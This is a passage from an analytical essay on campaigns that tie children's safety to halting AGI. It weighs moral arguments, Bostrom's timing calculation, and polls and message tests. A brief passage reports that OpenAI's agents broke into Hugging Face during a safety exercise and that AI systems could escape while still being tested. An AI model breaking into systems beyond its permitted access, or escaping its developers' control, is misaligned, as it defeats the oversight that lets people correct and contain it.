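The partners still disagree about what has gone wrong. Mandi Furniss, a mother who appears in the alliance's launch video, said that if companies can build machines that think, they can build machines "smart enough to protect our kids". On this view the companies know how to make AI safe and haven't bothered, so the threat of lawsuits should change their behaviour. AGI campaigners think the companies don't know how to control the systems they are trying to build. If they are right, lawsuits can punish companies for neglecting known precautions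 but won't provide a way to control these systems, because nobody has discovered one.

The two campaigns also need different remedies. On its web page *Screens Are Stealing a Generation's Joy & Well-Being*, Mothers Against Media Addiction says that unsafe online spaces shouldn't be available to children. Age limits and school bans apply this principle by keeping children away from a product while letting adults use it. Such restrictions would be useless against a superintelligence, which would endanger children whether or not they had an account.

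Child-safety campaigns risk some of their credibility by joining the campaign against AGI, because their evidence is specific and recent, and opponents would like to change the subject to science fiction. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken the governance of AI, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. An opponent could also accuse the institute of using grieving parents to promote an agenda they didn't choose. That would be unfair to Garcia, who endorsed the declaration herself, but the accusation would be harder to answer if the institute presented every parent who worries about chatbots as a supporter of the prohibition it seeks.

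### Would a law on chatbots be enough?

Strong laws on children and chatbots would give many of the parents in the coalition what they wanted, and the AGI campaigns could then lose their support. Companies could adapt to such laws much more easily than to a halt. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors, and it stayed in business. OpenAI has backed a child-safety ballot measure of its own.

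The White House's March 2026 recommendations for AI law included measures for children, but also encouraged rapid building of data centres and would have overridden state rules, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Neither side of the coalition accepted the deal. Many child-safety advocates thought the protections too weak, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) dismissed the plan as a "Big Tech wish list". A more generous offer to parents might divide the coalition.

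Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, expects the opposite. He sees child safety as the issue most likely to break the deadlock in Washington, according to poweredbyai.app's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. His model for testing AI is the American drug regulator. He thinks that once the law requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, people will ask for other tests, for example of whether an AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon or whether a superintelligence could overthrow the government.

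Protecting children can lead to much broader regulation, roughly as it did in American drug law. Congress first required proof that drugs were safe in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people, many of them children. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. But the second step took 24 years and another disaster, and the AGI campaigners are trying to prevent a disaster that they think nobody would survive.

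The comparison is also weak because a drug can't hurt the public while it sits in a laboratory, so the regulator can wait until the company wants to sell it. An AI system could escape while its makers are still testing it, and a test before release would then come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, when nobody was using them as a product.

The declaration calls for testing chatbots before release, but it calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before development begins, unless it is obvious that people could control those systems. The second demand is much larger because it would give a regulator power over what companies may try to build. Legislators who had voted for the chatbot tests would still need persuading that the government should have that power.

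## Is the argument from children's futures sound?

Campaigners make four arguments that AGI threatens children's futures. They usually make several at once, but a parent could accept one and reject the rest.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Years to lose | AI might kill everyone. Death is worse the more years it takes away, and children have the most years left. | The danger is greatest for children. |
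| No consent or vote | Companies are exposing everyone to a grave risk. Nobody should do that to people who have no say, and children have none. | The companies should stop. |
| Parental duty | Parents must protect their children from serious dangers. AGI is one, and parents can help to prevent it. | Parents should campaign for a halt. |
| An open future | Children should reach adulthood with the important choices about their lives still open. AGI could close them by taking away work, purpose or self-direction. | Nobody should build an AGI that does this, even if everyone would survive it. |

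### Years to lose

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, at year five on average. (Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk slightly higher.) *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the average American five-year-old another 74.5 years, or roughly 75, and the average 70-year-old another 16. If extinction came at year five, the child would lose 70 years and the older person 11. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, the child therefore loses 7 expected years of life and the 70-year-old loses 1.1.

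A 10 percent chance of extinction takes an expected 7 years from a child with 70 years left to live, and 1.1 years from a 70-year-old with 11 left. The child loses more than six times as much, but this counts only the harm. Suppose that in the other 90 percent of cases, AI improves medicine enough to extend everyone's remaining years by half. The child then gains 35 years and the 70-year-old gains 5.5, which average out to 31.5 and about 5 years once the chance of extinction is included. Both gain 4.5 times what they lose. If losses and gains are both proportional to the years people have left, the child and the 70-year-old should accept the same gamble, so age alone doesn't settle whether anyone should build AGI.

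Age matters in deciding whether to wait. At 2024 death rates, 99.86 percent of American five-year-olds would live through a ten-year pause, compared with 75.6 percent of 70-year-olds and about 44 percent of 80-year-olds. Suppose that the benefits of AI are so large that people care only about living to receive them, and that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent.

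| Chance of living to receive the benefits | Age 5 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives now, with a 10 percent risk | 90% | 90% |
| AI arrives after a ten-year pause, with a 5 percent risk | 95% | 72% |

The pause is good for the child and bad for the 70-year-old. It would be bad for the 70-year-old even if it removed the risk completely, because 75.6 percent is less than 90 percent. For the child, a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by as little as 0.13 percentage points. This is a much better argument for a pause than the bare claim that children have the most to lose.

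Campaigners can fairly say that a pause would help most children if it made AI safer, but not that it would help all of them. A child with a fatal disease and five years to live would die during the pause, and might have lived if AI had produced a cure. About one American five-year-old in 700 dies before the age of 15, and a newborn is five times as likely to die within ten years. A halt that allowed specialised medical AI, as the one MIRI proposes would, might save some of the sick children, though nobody knows how many.

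### Bostrom's case for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, has published the most developed calculation on the other side. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive is in that position, because ageing or disease will eventually kill them.

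Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent. For a child with 75 years left, the limit is still about 95 percent. Age matters more if the benefit is modest. If superintelligence gave every survivor 20 extra years, a launch would raise a 70-year-old's life expectancy as long as the risk was below 56 percent, but a five-year-old's only if it was below 21 percent.

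These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. His rule is roughly to keep waiting as long as another year lowers the chance of extinction by more than the average person's chance of dying that year, which he sets at 2.5 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only one percentage point, so by his rule it is better to launch at once.

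The 2.5 percent is too high for a short wait. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, but by his own count 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the people alive. With that figure, waiting at least a year is the better choice in the same example.

By Bostrom's rule, a healthy child should wait much longer. A five-year-old's chance of dying is about 0.014 percent a year for the next decade, so the child should wait about twenty years if research kept cutting the risk from AGI at the same rate. Bostrom expects progress to slow eventually, which would shorten the wait, but he agrees that young, healthy people can reasonably wait longer than the old and the gravely ill.

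Bostrom replies that this is a reason to hurry if policy gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose if superintelligence goes badly and the least time to wait for it to become safer. Some people would object that the old have already had their share of life. On this "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Bostrom admits that this would justify significantly longer delays, but he rejects the view. He thinks extra years seem worth less in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

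He also does not think that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has the better claim.

That argument is persuasive for the two patients, who would otherwise live equally long, but extinction would kill people at different ages. If it came in five years, today's five-year-olds would die at 10 and today's 70-year-olds at 75. Bostrom judges who is worst off by how people's lives would go without AGI, and by that measure most children in rich countries are fortunate. Someone who compared how long people lived in each outcome would count the dead children among the worst off, and would want to take fewer risks.

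Bostrom also considers that people care about their families. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This seems doubtful, because many grandparents would gladly give up some of their remaining years to make a grandchild safer, and few would want the grandchild to do the same for them.

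In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people want. By that calculation Häggström, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry for superintelligence than a child, but he cares about future generations and finds the idea of rushing abhorrent. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, critics including Jan Kulveit add that people want their children to survive and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that he wouldn't defend his narrow standpoint as the correct one, only as part of a more plausible view. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

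Bostrom doesn't endorse any particular policy, and he doesn't oppose all pauses. He sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would reach AGI quickly, then perhaps pause for a few months or years to test it before releasing it widely. PauseAI would stop them much earlier. The two sides also disagree about how long a pause should last.

### What if the 10 percent is wrong?

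Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the risk himself, but he told CNN that anybody who puts a number on it is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates as high as 99.99 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

If the risk is 1 percent, the child in the illustration loses about eight months instead of seven years. If it is 0.01 percent, the child loses less than three days. At every level of risk the child loses about six times as much as the 70-year-old, but when the risk is very low, both lose very little. The argument from years can show who would bear most of the danger, but campaigners need separate evidence that the danger is large.

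The argument also needs evidence that a pause would reduce the risk. Even a tiny reduction would benefit a healthy child, but nobody can measure a change of 0.13 percentage points when the risk itself is a guess. A pause could also make things worse, which Forethought fears would happen if Plan A collapsed, and children would then have the most to lose.

### Consent and the vote

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most jurisdictions don't let children vote. Children also can't give informed consent to a risk to their lives. Häggström argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because he thinks requiring it would amount to a blanket prohibition. Requiring every child's consent would certainly have that effect, since some children will always be too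 young to consent.

Because children can't consent, adults have to decide for them, as they do when they build roads or agree to an operation. Most people think adults should make such decisions in the child's interest. If they are right, the lack of consent doesn't settle whether to take the gamble. That depends on whether the gamble is good for children, and so on the disputed probabilities.

Like children, adults in Kenya and everywhere else outside the United States can't vote on American AI policy. The complaint about having no say is fair, but it applies to most of the world, and children's age adds only a little to it.

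Children's inability to vote supports a pause better than it supports a permanent ban. Children who are now 8 would be 18 at the end of a ten-year pause and could vote on what to do next. Extinction would take away that chance for good. With a permanent ban, today's adults would also be deciding for them, although later governments could repeal it.

Governments could also give children more of a voice without halting AGI development. They could lower the voting age, or appoint an official to speak for people who can't vote yet. Israel's parliament has had a commissioner for future generations, according to a contributor's biography in IGJR's *Children's and Young People's Rights*. Such an official might argue for or against a halt.

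### What do parents owe their children?

Almost everyone agrees that parents should protect their children from serious danger, but it is much less clear that this obliges them to campaign. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that people who take on rights over a child must meet certain basic expectations, so that the arrangement is in the child's best interest, and owe nothing more. Parents could meet those expectations without campaigning.

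Many parents would hold themselves to a higher standard, but they still have to consider what they can achieve. Fitting a car seat makes one particular child safer, while joining a march changes the odds of an international treaty by an amount too small to measure, and that change affects every child in the world about equally. The duty to march is therefore more like a citizen's duty to vote than a parent's duty to feed a child, and people without children have it too.

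The duty also doesn't settle which side parents should take. A mother who thinks AGI might kill her healthy son has a reason to campaign for a pause. If her son had a fatal disease that AGI might cure, the same duty could lead her to campaign against a pause.

### An open future

Suppose AGI arrives without killing anyone, and machines do every job better than people can and make most of the important decisions. Sam Kirchner expressed a similar worry when he spoke of a "Psychological Threat" to people who find meaning in their work. Of the four arguments, only this one would still apply if researchers had solved the control problem.

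The argument resembles an idea in "The Child's Right to an Open Future", a 1980 paper by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Adults have rights that small children can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that adults must keep these rights safe until the child is old enough, much as a trustee looks after money for an heir. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes them as "autonomy rights in escrow". Somebody can violate such a right long before the child can use it. In Feinberg's example, cutting off a baby's legs violates its right to walk down the street, although the baby can't walk yet.

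In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Joseph Millum distinguishes three versions of the right. The strong version protects every option the grown child might permissibly choose, as far as feasible. The moderate version protects a reasonable range of options. The weak version protects only the child's ability to become someone who can make choices.

An AGI that took over most jobs would violate the strong version, but so would almost any important invention, as cars did when they ended most careers in driving horses. Ordinary parents violate it too, because a child who spends every afternoon at the piano can't spend those afternoons playing football.

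The moderate version is more sensible, but whether AGI violates it depends on what people would have instead of jobs. Someone with no hope of paid work but a secure income and the freedom to study, travel and raise a family might have more good options than many workers have now, while someone who depended on the goodwill of a few very rich people would have fewer. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper fears the second outcome, arguing that powerful people could dominate everyone else forever if they made AI obedient only to themselves. A child born into that world would have little control over their own life, however long they lived.

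Children who let chatbots do their thinking might never learn to make choices for themselves, which would violate even the weak version. But Fairplay says something similar about products already in schools, so this concern is a reason to restrict chatbots whether or not anyone builds AGI.

Millum doubts that Feinberg established a right to an open future. He points out that cutting off a baby's legs is an assault on the baby, so the example can't show that future options are protected separately. The baby also loses the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing access to some particular walks. Respecting people's choices means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no such decisions to respect yet, so Millum thinks the adult's right can't simply be extended back to childhood. In a separate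 paper, *No right to an open future*, he argues that the reasonable claims people make in the name of such a right depend on the child's interests or on other, less disputed rights.

Campaigners could accept this and still say that it is bad for people to grow up with no control over their lives. But their argument would be weaker, because other benefits can outweigh a child's interests, whereas people usually treat a right as a limit on what anyone may do to a child, even for good reasons. If AGI cured most diseases but left people with less to do, a parent might reasonably think that was a good exchange.

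*Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* describes how people have used Feinberg's idea against cloning and genetic engineering, without agreeing on how those technologies threaten a child's open future. The idea can also support the case against restricting AGI, because AGI could open some futures even if it closed others, and a permanent ban would close whatever futures only AGI could open. Bostrom argued in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that life could still be meaningful when nobody needs to work. Häggström suspects that most readers reacted to Bostrom's scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

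Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, points out that comparing parents to trustees leaves it unclear who appoints them. This problem is worse for AGI, because nobody has appointed either the AI companies or the campaigners as trustees for the world's children.

### Lee Edelman and politics in the name of the Child

The literary theorist Lee Edelman objects to all political argument on behalf of children. In his 2004 book *No Future*, he capitalizes "the Child" to mean a symbol of innocence and promise rather than any real child. The New Inquiry's *Against a Dream Deferred* quotes his claim that all politics confirms "the absolute value of reproductive futurism", his name for the belief in a future with the Child as its emblem. Because nobody wants to be against children, anyone who speaks for the Child is very hard to oppose.

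Edelman was writing about the treatment of gay people. In *Queer Post-Politics*, Brenkman (2002) lists some of Edelman's examples from an earlier essay, including Save Our Children, Anita Bryant's campaign against gay rights. Brenkman summarises the argument as saying that the better future these campaigns promise to the Child is present society without the people who trouble it.

Part of this criticism applies to the Future of Life Institute's Protect What's Human campaign. Its advertisement shows a childhood of teachers and first dates that looks very much like the parents' own, and includes nothing about what today's children would choose. Many people were miserable at school, and some of them might have preferred a patient machine to the teachers they had.

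Edelman's objection is much weaker against the argument from years. The five-year-old in the illustration represents millions of actual children who would die along with everyone else, and we don't have to idealise childhood to think that would be terrible. Edelman also goes too far in condemning all politics that looks to the future. Brenkman replies that politics can change society as well as reproduce it, and that the gay and feminist movements have already changed a good deal by working for legal and political reform. Power writes in *Non-Reproductive Futurism* (2009) that Edelman applies his term to all political thinking about the future. His theory would then object equally to Bryant's campaign and to a campaign for a cancer drug, so it isn't much help in judging either.

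His criticism is still a useful warning about who gets to speak. People without children would die in an extinction too, and they can make every argument in this debate except that they have a duty to their own children. A campaign that introduces its supporters as mothers and fathers may suggest that other adults care less about the future. Parents can describe a particular fear from experience, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether AGI is dangerous or entitle them to a larger say in what governments do about it.

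### Is it wrong to frighten parents?

Fear can be a reasonable response to information. Molly Kinder, the mother in Shammas's report, was frightened by what people inside the AI companies had said, not by an advertisement aimed at her. If they are right, it would be a mistake for a parent not to be afraid. Doctors and road-safety campaigners also frighten parents on purpose, and few people object when the danger is real and the advice works.

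An appeal to fear becomes manipulative when it makes people more afraid than the evidence justifies, or leaves out something they need to know. John Sherman's description of families "slaughtered" does the first, because it presents a disputed possibility as a vivid event. Campaigners do the second when they tell parents that children have the most to lose without mentioning that children may also have the most to gain. Honest campaigners would tell parents that experts disagree widely about the risk, that a pause would probably be good for healthy children if it made AI safer, and that it could be very bad for some sick children.

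Opponents of a halt should meet the same standard. Someone who tells parents that a pause will kill children who have cancer is appealing to the same fear, and usually doesn't know whether AGI would cure those children in time or kill them.

Even an accurate warning can do harm. A parent can act on a warning about car seats in an afternoon and then stop worrying, but there is no equivalent for AGI, so the worry may last for years. Sherman wanted families to talk about extinction at the kitchen table, where it would also be heard by children, who could do even less about it than their parents.

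## Does talk of children persuade more people than talk of extinction?

Organisers appeal to parents because they expect it to work. In the only message test that directly compared harm to children with extinction, Americans said the messages about children were more likely to make them act. But when pollsters only ask people whether they agree, protecting children and prohibiting superintelligence get almost equal support. No study seems to have tested whether worrying about children makes people more likely to want AGI halted.

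### Agreeing, caring and acting

A mother might tell a pollster that governments should ban superintelligence, then vote based on food prices and never mention AI to her representative. She agrees with the campaigners, but the issue has low salience for her, meaning other issues matter more. Most polls measure only agreement, which takes no effort, but PauseAI's strategy depends on people acting, because legislators notice the constituents who write to them.

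The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows that people can believe AI is dangerous without ranking it among their main concerns. The magazine polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since someone can care about AI and still put health care and living costs first.

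A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about 5 percent ranked AI that high. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether people treated it as a top issue.

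How important AI seems to the public also depends on the survey question. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. A worry about the next five years may not affect how someone votes now.

### The survey of five countries

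In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation (2025), the group of marketing specialists that works on AI safety, surveyed more than 10,000 people to find out which worries might move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample as about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the foundation.

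Sixty percent of respondents worried about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Among parents, 52 percent worried that their children might become friends with an AI, and 69 percent that they might form a romantic relationship with one. These are worries about companion chatbots, which a ban on AGI would still allow.

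Some campaigners cite the survey as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. But the foundation questioned people only in June 2025, so the 67 percent must come from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question in other countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report no such fall, and write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls, including the foundation's own survey. To support their claim, campaigners would need results from two matching questions.

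### The American message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

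Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about extinction did worst. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, so the subject probably mattered more than the exact words. According to the abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was second-worst for some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

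People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. People without children still ranked the children theme second. A campaign about children could therefore appeal well beyond parents, and grandparents may be a better audience than the mothers and fathers John Sherman planned to reach with *Unsafe Mode*.

When people have to choose between messages, one comes last even if all of them would have worked. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. The results also rely on people's own predictions of what would make them act. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, but many thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the winning theme might not produce much political action.

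### Three psychological barriers

The paper offers three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get their attention, but then they defend themselves by dismissing it.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
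- People engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Psychologists have documented these tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the tendencies explain reactions to AI. A simpler explanation is that people don't usually campaign against something they don't expect to happen, and the paper cites research in which both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely.

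Nuclear war is hard for the theory to explain, because it also threatens mass death and yet people took to the streets over it. The paper explains this by noting that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. Women Strike for Peace fits this explanation quite well, since strontium-90 in children's teeth made a global danger personal.

### The British message test

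Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial. Its director of research, Markus Ostarek, led the study of Just Stop Oil's motorway protests. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the organisation described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It intended the results for AI safety campaigners and their funders.

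The trial, from March 2026, involved 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned people to read about different harms, and measured how willing they were to act afterward. On the index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the petition was for regulating AI, not halting it.

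Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who wants faster development, probably had this study in mind when he wrote about a large test by a British group in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He said the extinction argument had largely failed, while warfare and environmental harm did better. He added that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. His remark about children fits the American test much better than the British one, which apparently had no message about children and AI companions and found that the closest theme, damage to relationships, did badly.

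Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American researchers didn't test environmental harm, so it might have come first there too. But extinction came last in both countries, under two different methods, which is the firmest result from either test. The evidence for children comes only from the American test.

### Does the wording decide the result?

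The Future of Life Institute asked about children and superintelligence in the same poll, to accompany the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which covers both subjects. The institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that pollsters surveyed 1,004 likely American voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February 2026. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

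The gap is four points, so talk of children has almost no advantage when people only have to say they agree. The two figures add up to 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of the sample must have supported both measures. But the overlap doesn't show that concern for children led anybody to support the prohibition.

Both statements are also hard to disagree with. "Manipulative" implies that something is wrong, and few people would want a company to build a superintelligence before it was shown to be safe. As published, neither statement mentions a drawback, such as losing improvements to products people use or falling behind China.

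Two polls on state AI laws better show how much mentioning children can add to support. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's media charity Common Sense Media, reports a survey of 1,022 voters taken while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Fifty-nine percent opposed the ban. Support for leaving states free to pass such laws rose to 70 percent when the question said the ban could roll back protections for children and teenagers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, found a larger difference. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, while 81 percent thought Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online.

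Some of the second increase probably reflects a change of subject, because a voter can want states to protect children online without wanting them to regulate all AI. The first increase is more clearly due to wording, since the question included a reason to oppose the ban and apparently none to support it. Both increases were in support for state laws on products, not for stopping AGI.

The number of Americans who seem to want a halt depends heavily on the other choices pollsters offer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both.

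Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four speeds of AI development to choose from. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 43 percent had this concern but didn't choose to stop.

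The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, also offered voters alternatives. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) describes an online sample of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also from the institute, reports that mandatory safety standards beat each alternative voters were shown, and that no regulation always lost.

At least some of the opposition to superintelligence is real, though, rather than created by sponsors. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than people at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed letting companies build it and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

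| Poll | What people could support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Just under 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until proven safe | 69% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposing companies that build superintelligence | 58% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four choices | 30% |

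The two questions differ in subject as well as in the choices offered, and "superintelligence" sounds more alarming than "powerful AI". Still, a campaigner who quotes the 69 percent without the 30 percent misleads legislators about how many voters would choose a halt over a slowdown.

### Did September 2026 change people's minds?

Both message tests took place before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his posts drew more than 100 million views in September. People clearly engaged with the extinction message then, at least for long enough to read and share a post. This seriously weakens the strongest version of the case against talking about extinction, which is the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

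The effect on opinion is harder to see. In February, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 percent (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls are too different to show whether the share rose, fell or held steady, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose an answer. Leaving out the unsure would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent.

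Quinnipiac provides a better comparison because it asked one of its questions in both March and September. In September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer about daily life.

Extinction itself has no such baseline. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The figure probably came from the Politico poll that Landymore (2026) described two days later in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. It isn't comparable with the 27 percent who told The Argument in the early summer that extinction was likely, because someone can see a moderate risk of an event and still think it unlikely.

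Other September results are closer to the earlier findings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In the October poll, which followed a month of news about extinction, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

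Nobody seems to have repeated a message test since September, so the ranking could have changed. The messenger may also matter. Test participants read a sentence on a screen, whereas Coxon had given up his job and a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him. His success may show that a credible insider can get attention for a warning that does poorly in an advertisement.

### Should campaigns lead with extinction anyway?

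Many campaigners think they should warn about extinction, whatever the tests show. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley was still teaching video creators to warn people that AI could wipe out humanity.

A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots, then learns that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction, may feel deceived. Opponents also notice when campaigns choose messages this way. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message turns people against AI.

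Supporters who joined because of chatbots may also leave once legislators pass a law on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger, but hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that the effort could go no further than age limits, and that campaigners would have to deliberately connect present harms to those more dangerous systems, which would at some point require explaining extinction.

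Another argument is that people dismiss the risk because nobody has explained it to them properly. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, tested this in a pilot study, apparently in early 2025. A hundred Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and about 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

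The study is too weak to support Wilson's claim of a definitive finding that such texts can change people's minds. It had no control group, and it asked people directly how the text had affected them, which encourages them to say that it had. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. No one read about children or jobs, so the study can't show that extinction is the better subject to lead with.

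The University of Zurich describes three much larger online experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present threats. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Talk of extinction therefore doesn't seem to crowd out other worries, as some AI ethicists feared it would. But raising concern doesn't necessarily lead people to act, and talk of extinction did badly at prompting action in the British trial.

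ControlAI's staff talked directly about extinction when they briefed the British parliamentarians who now support its call for regulation. This is good evidence that the message can persuade legislators who have time to ask questions, but weaker evidence that it would work in public advertising or win support for a ban.

On present evidence, a group that wants signatures for AI regulation should probably lead with something more concrete than extinction. Children are a reasonable choice in the United States, though jobs did better there, and in Britain the environment looks stronger. A group that wants AGI halted has much less evidence to guide it. A parent who hears only about harm from chatbots has been given a reason to fix or restrict them, but no reason to stop AGI.

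The tests also don't cover the argument campaigners make to parents, that AGI could kill their children or take away their futures. The American researchers treated children and extinction as rival themes. An experiment could show some people a story about a chatbot, others a warning about extinction, and others a warning about what extinction would mean for their children, then ask all of them whether they want a halt and invite them to sign a petition for one. This needn't be expensive, since Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its experiments in two countries.

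## How have the press, companies and politicians answered appeals to children's futures?

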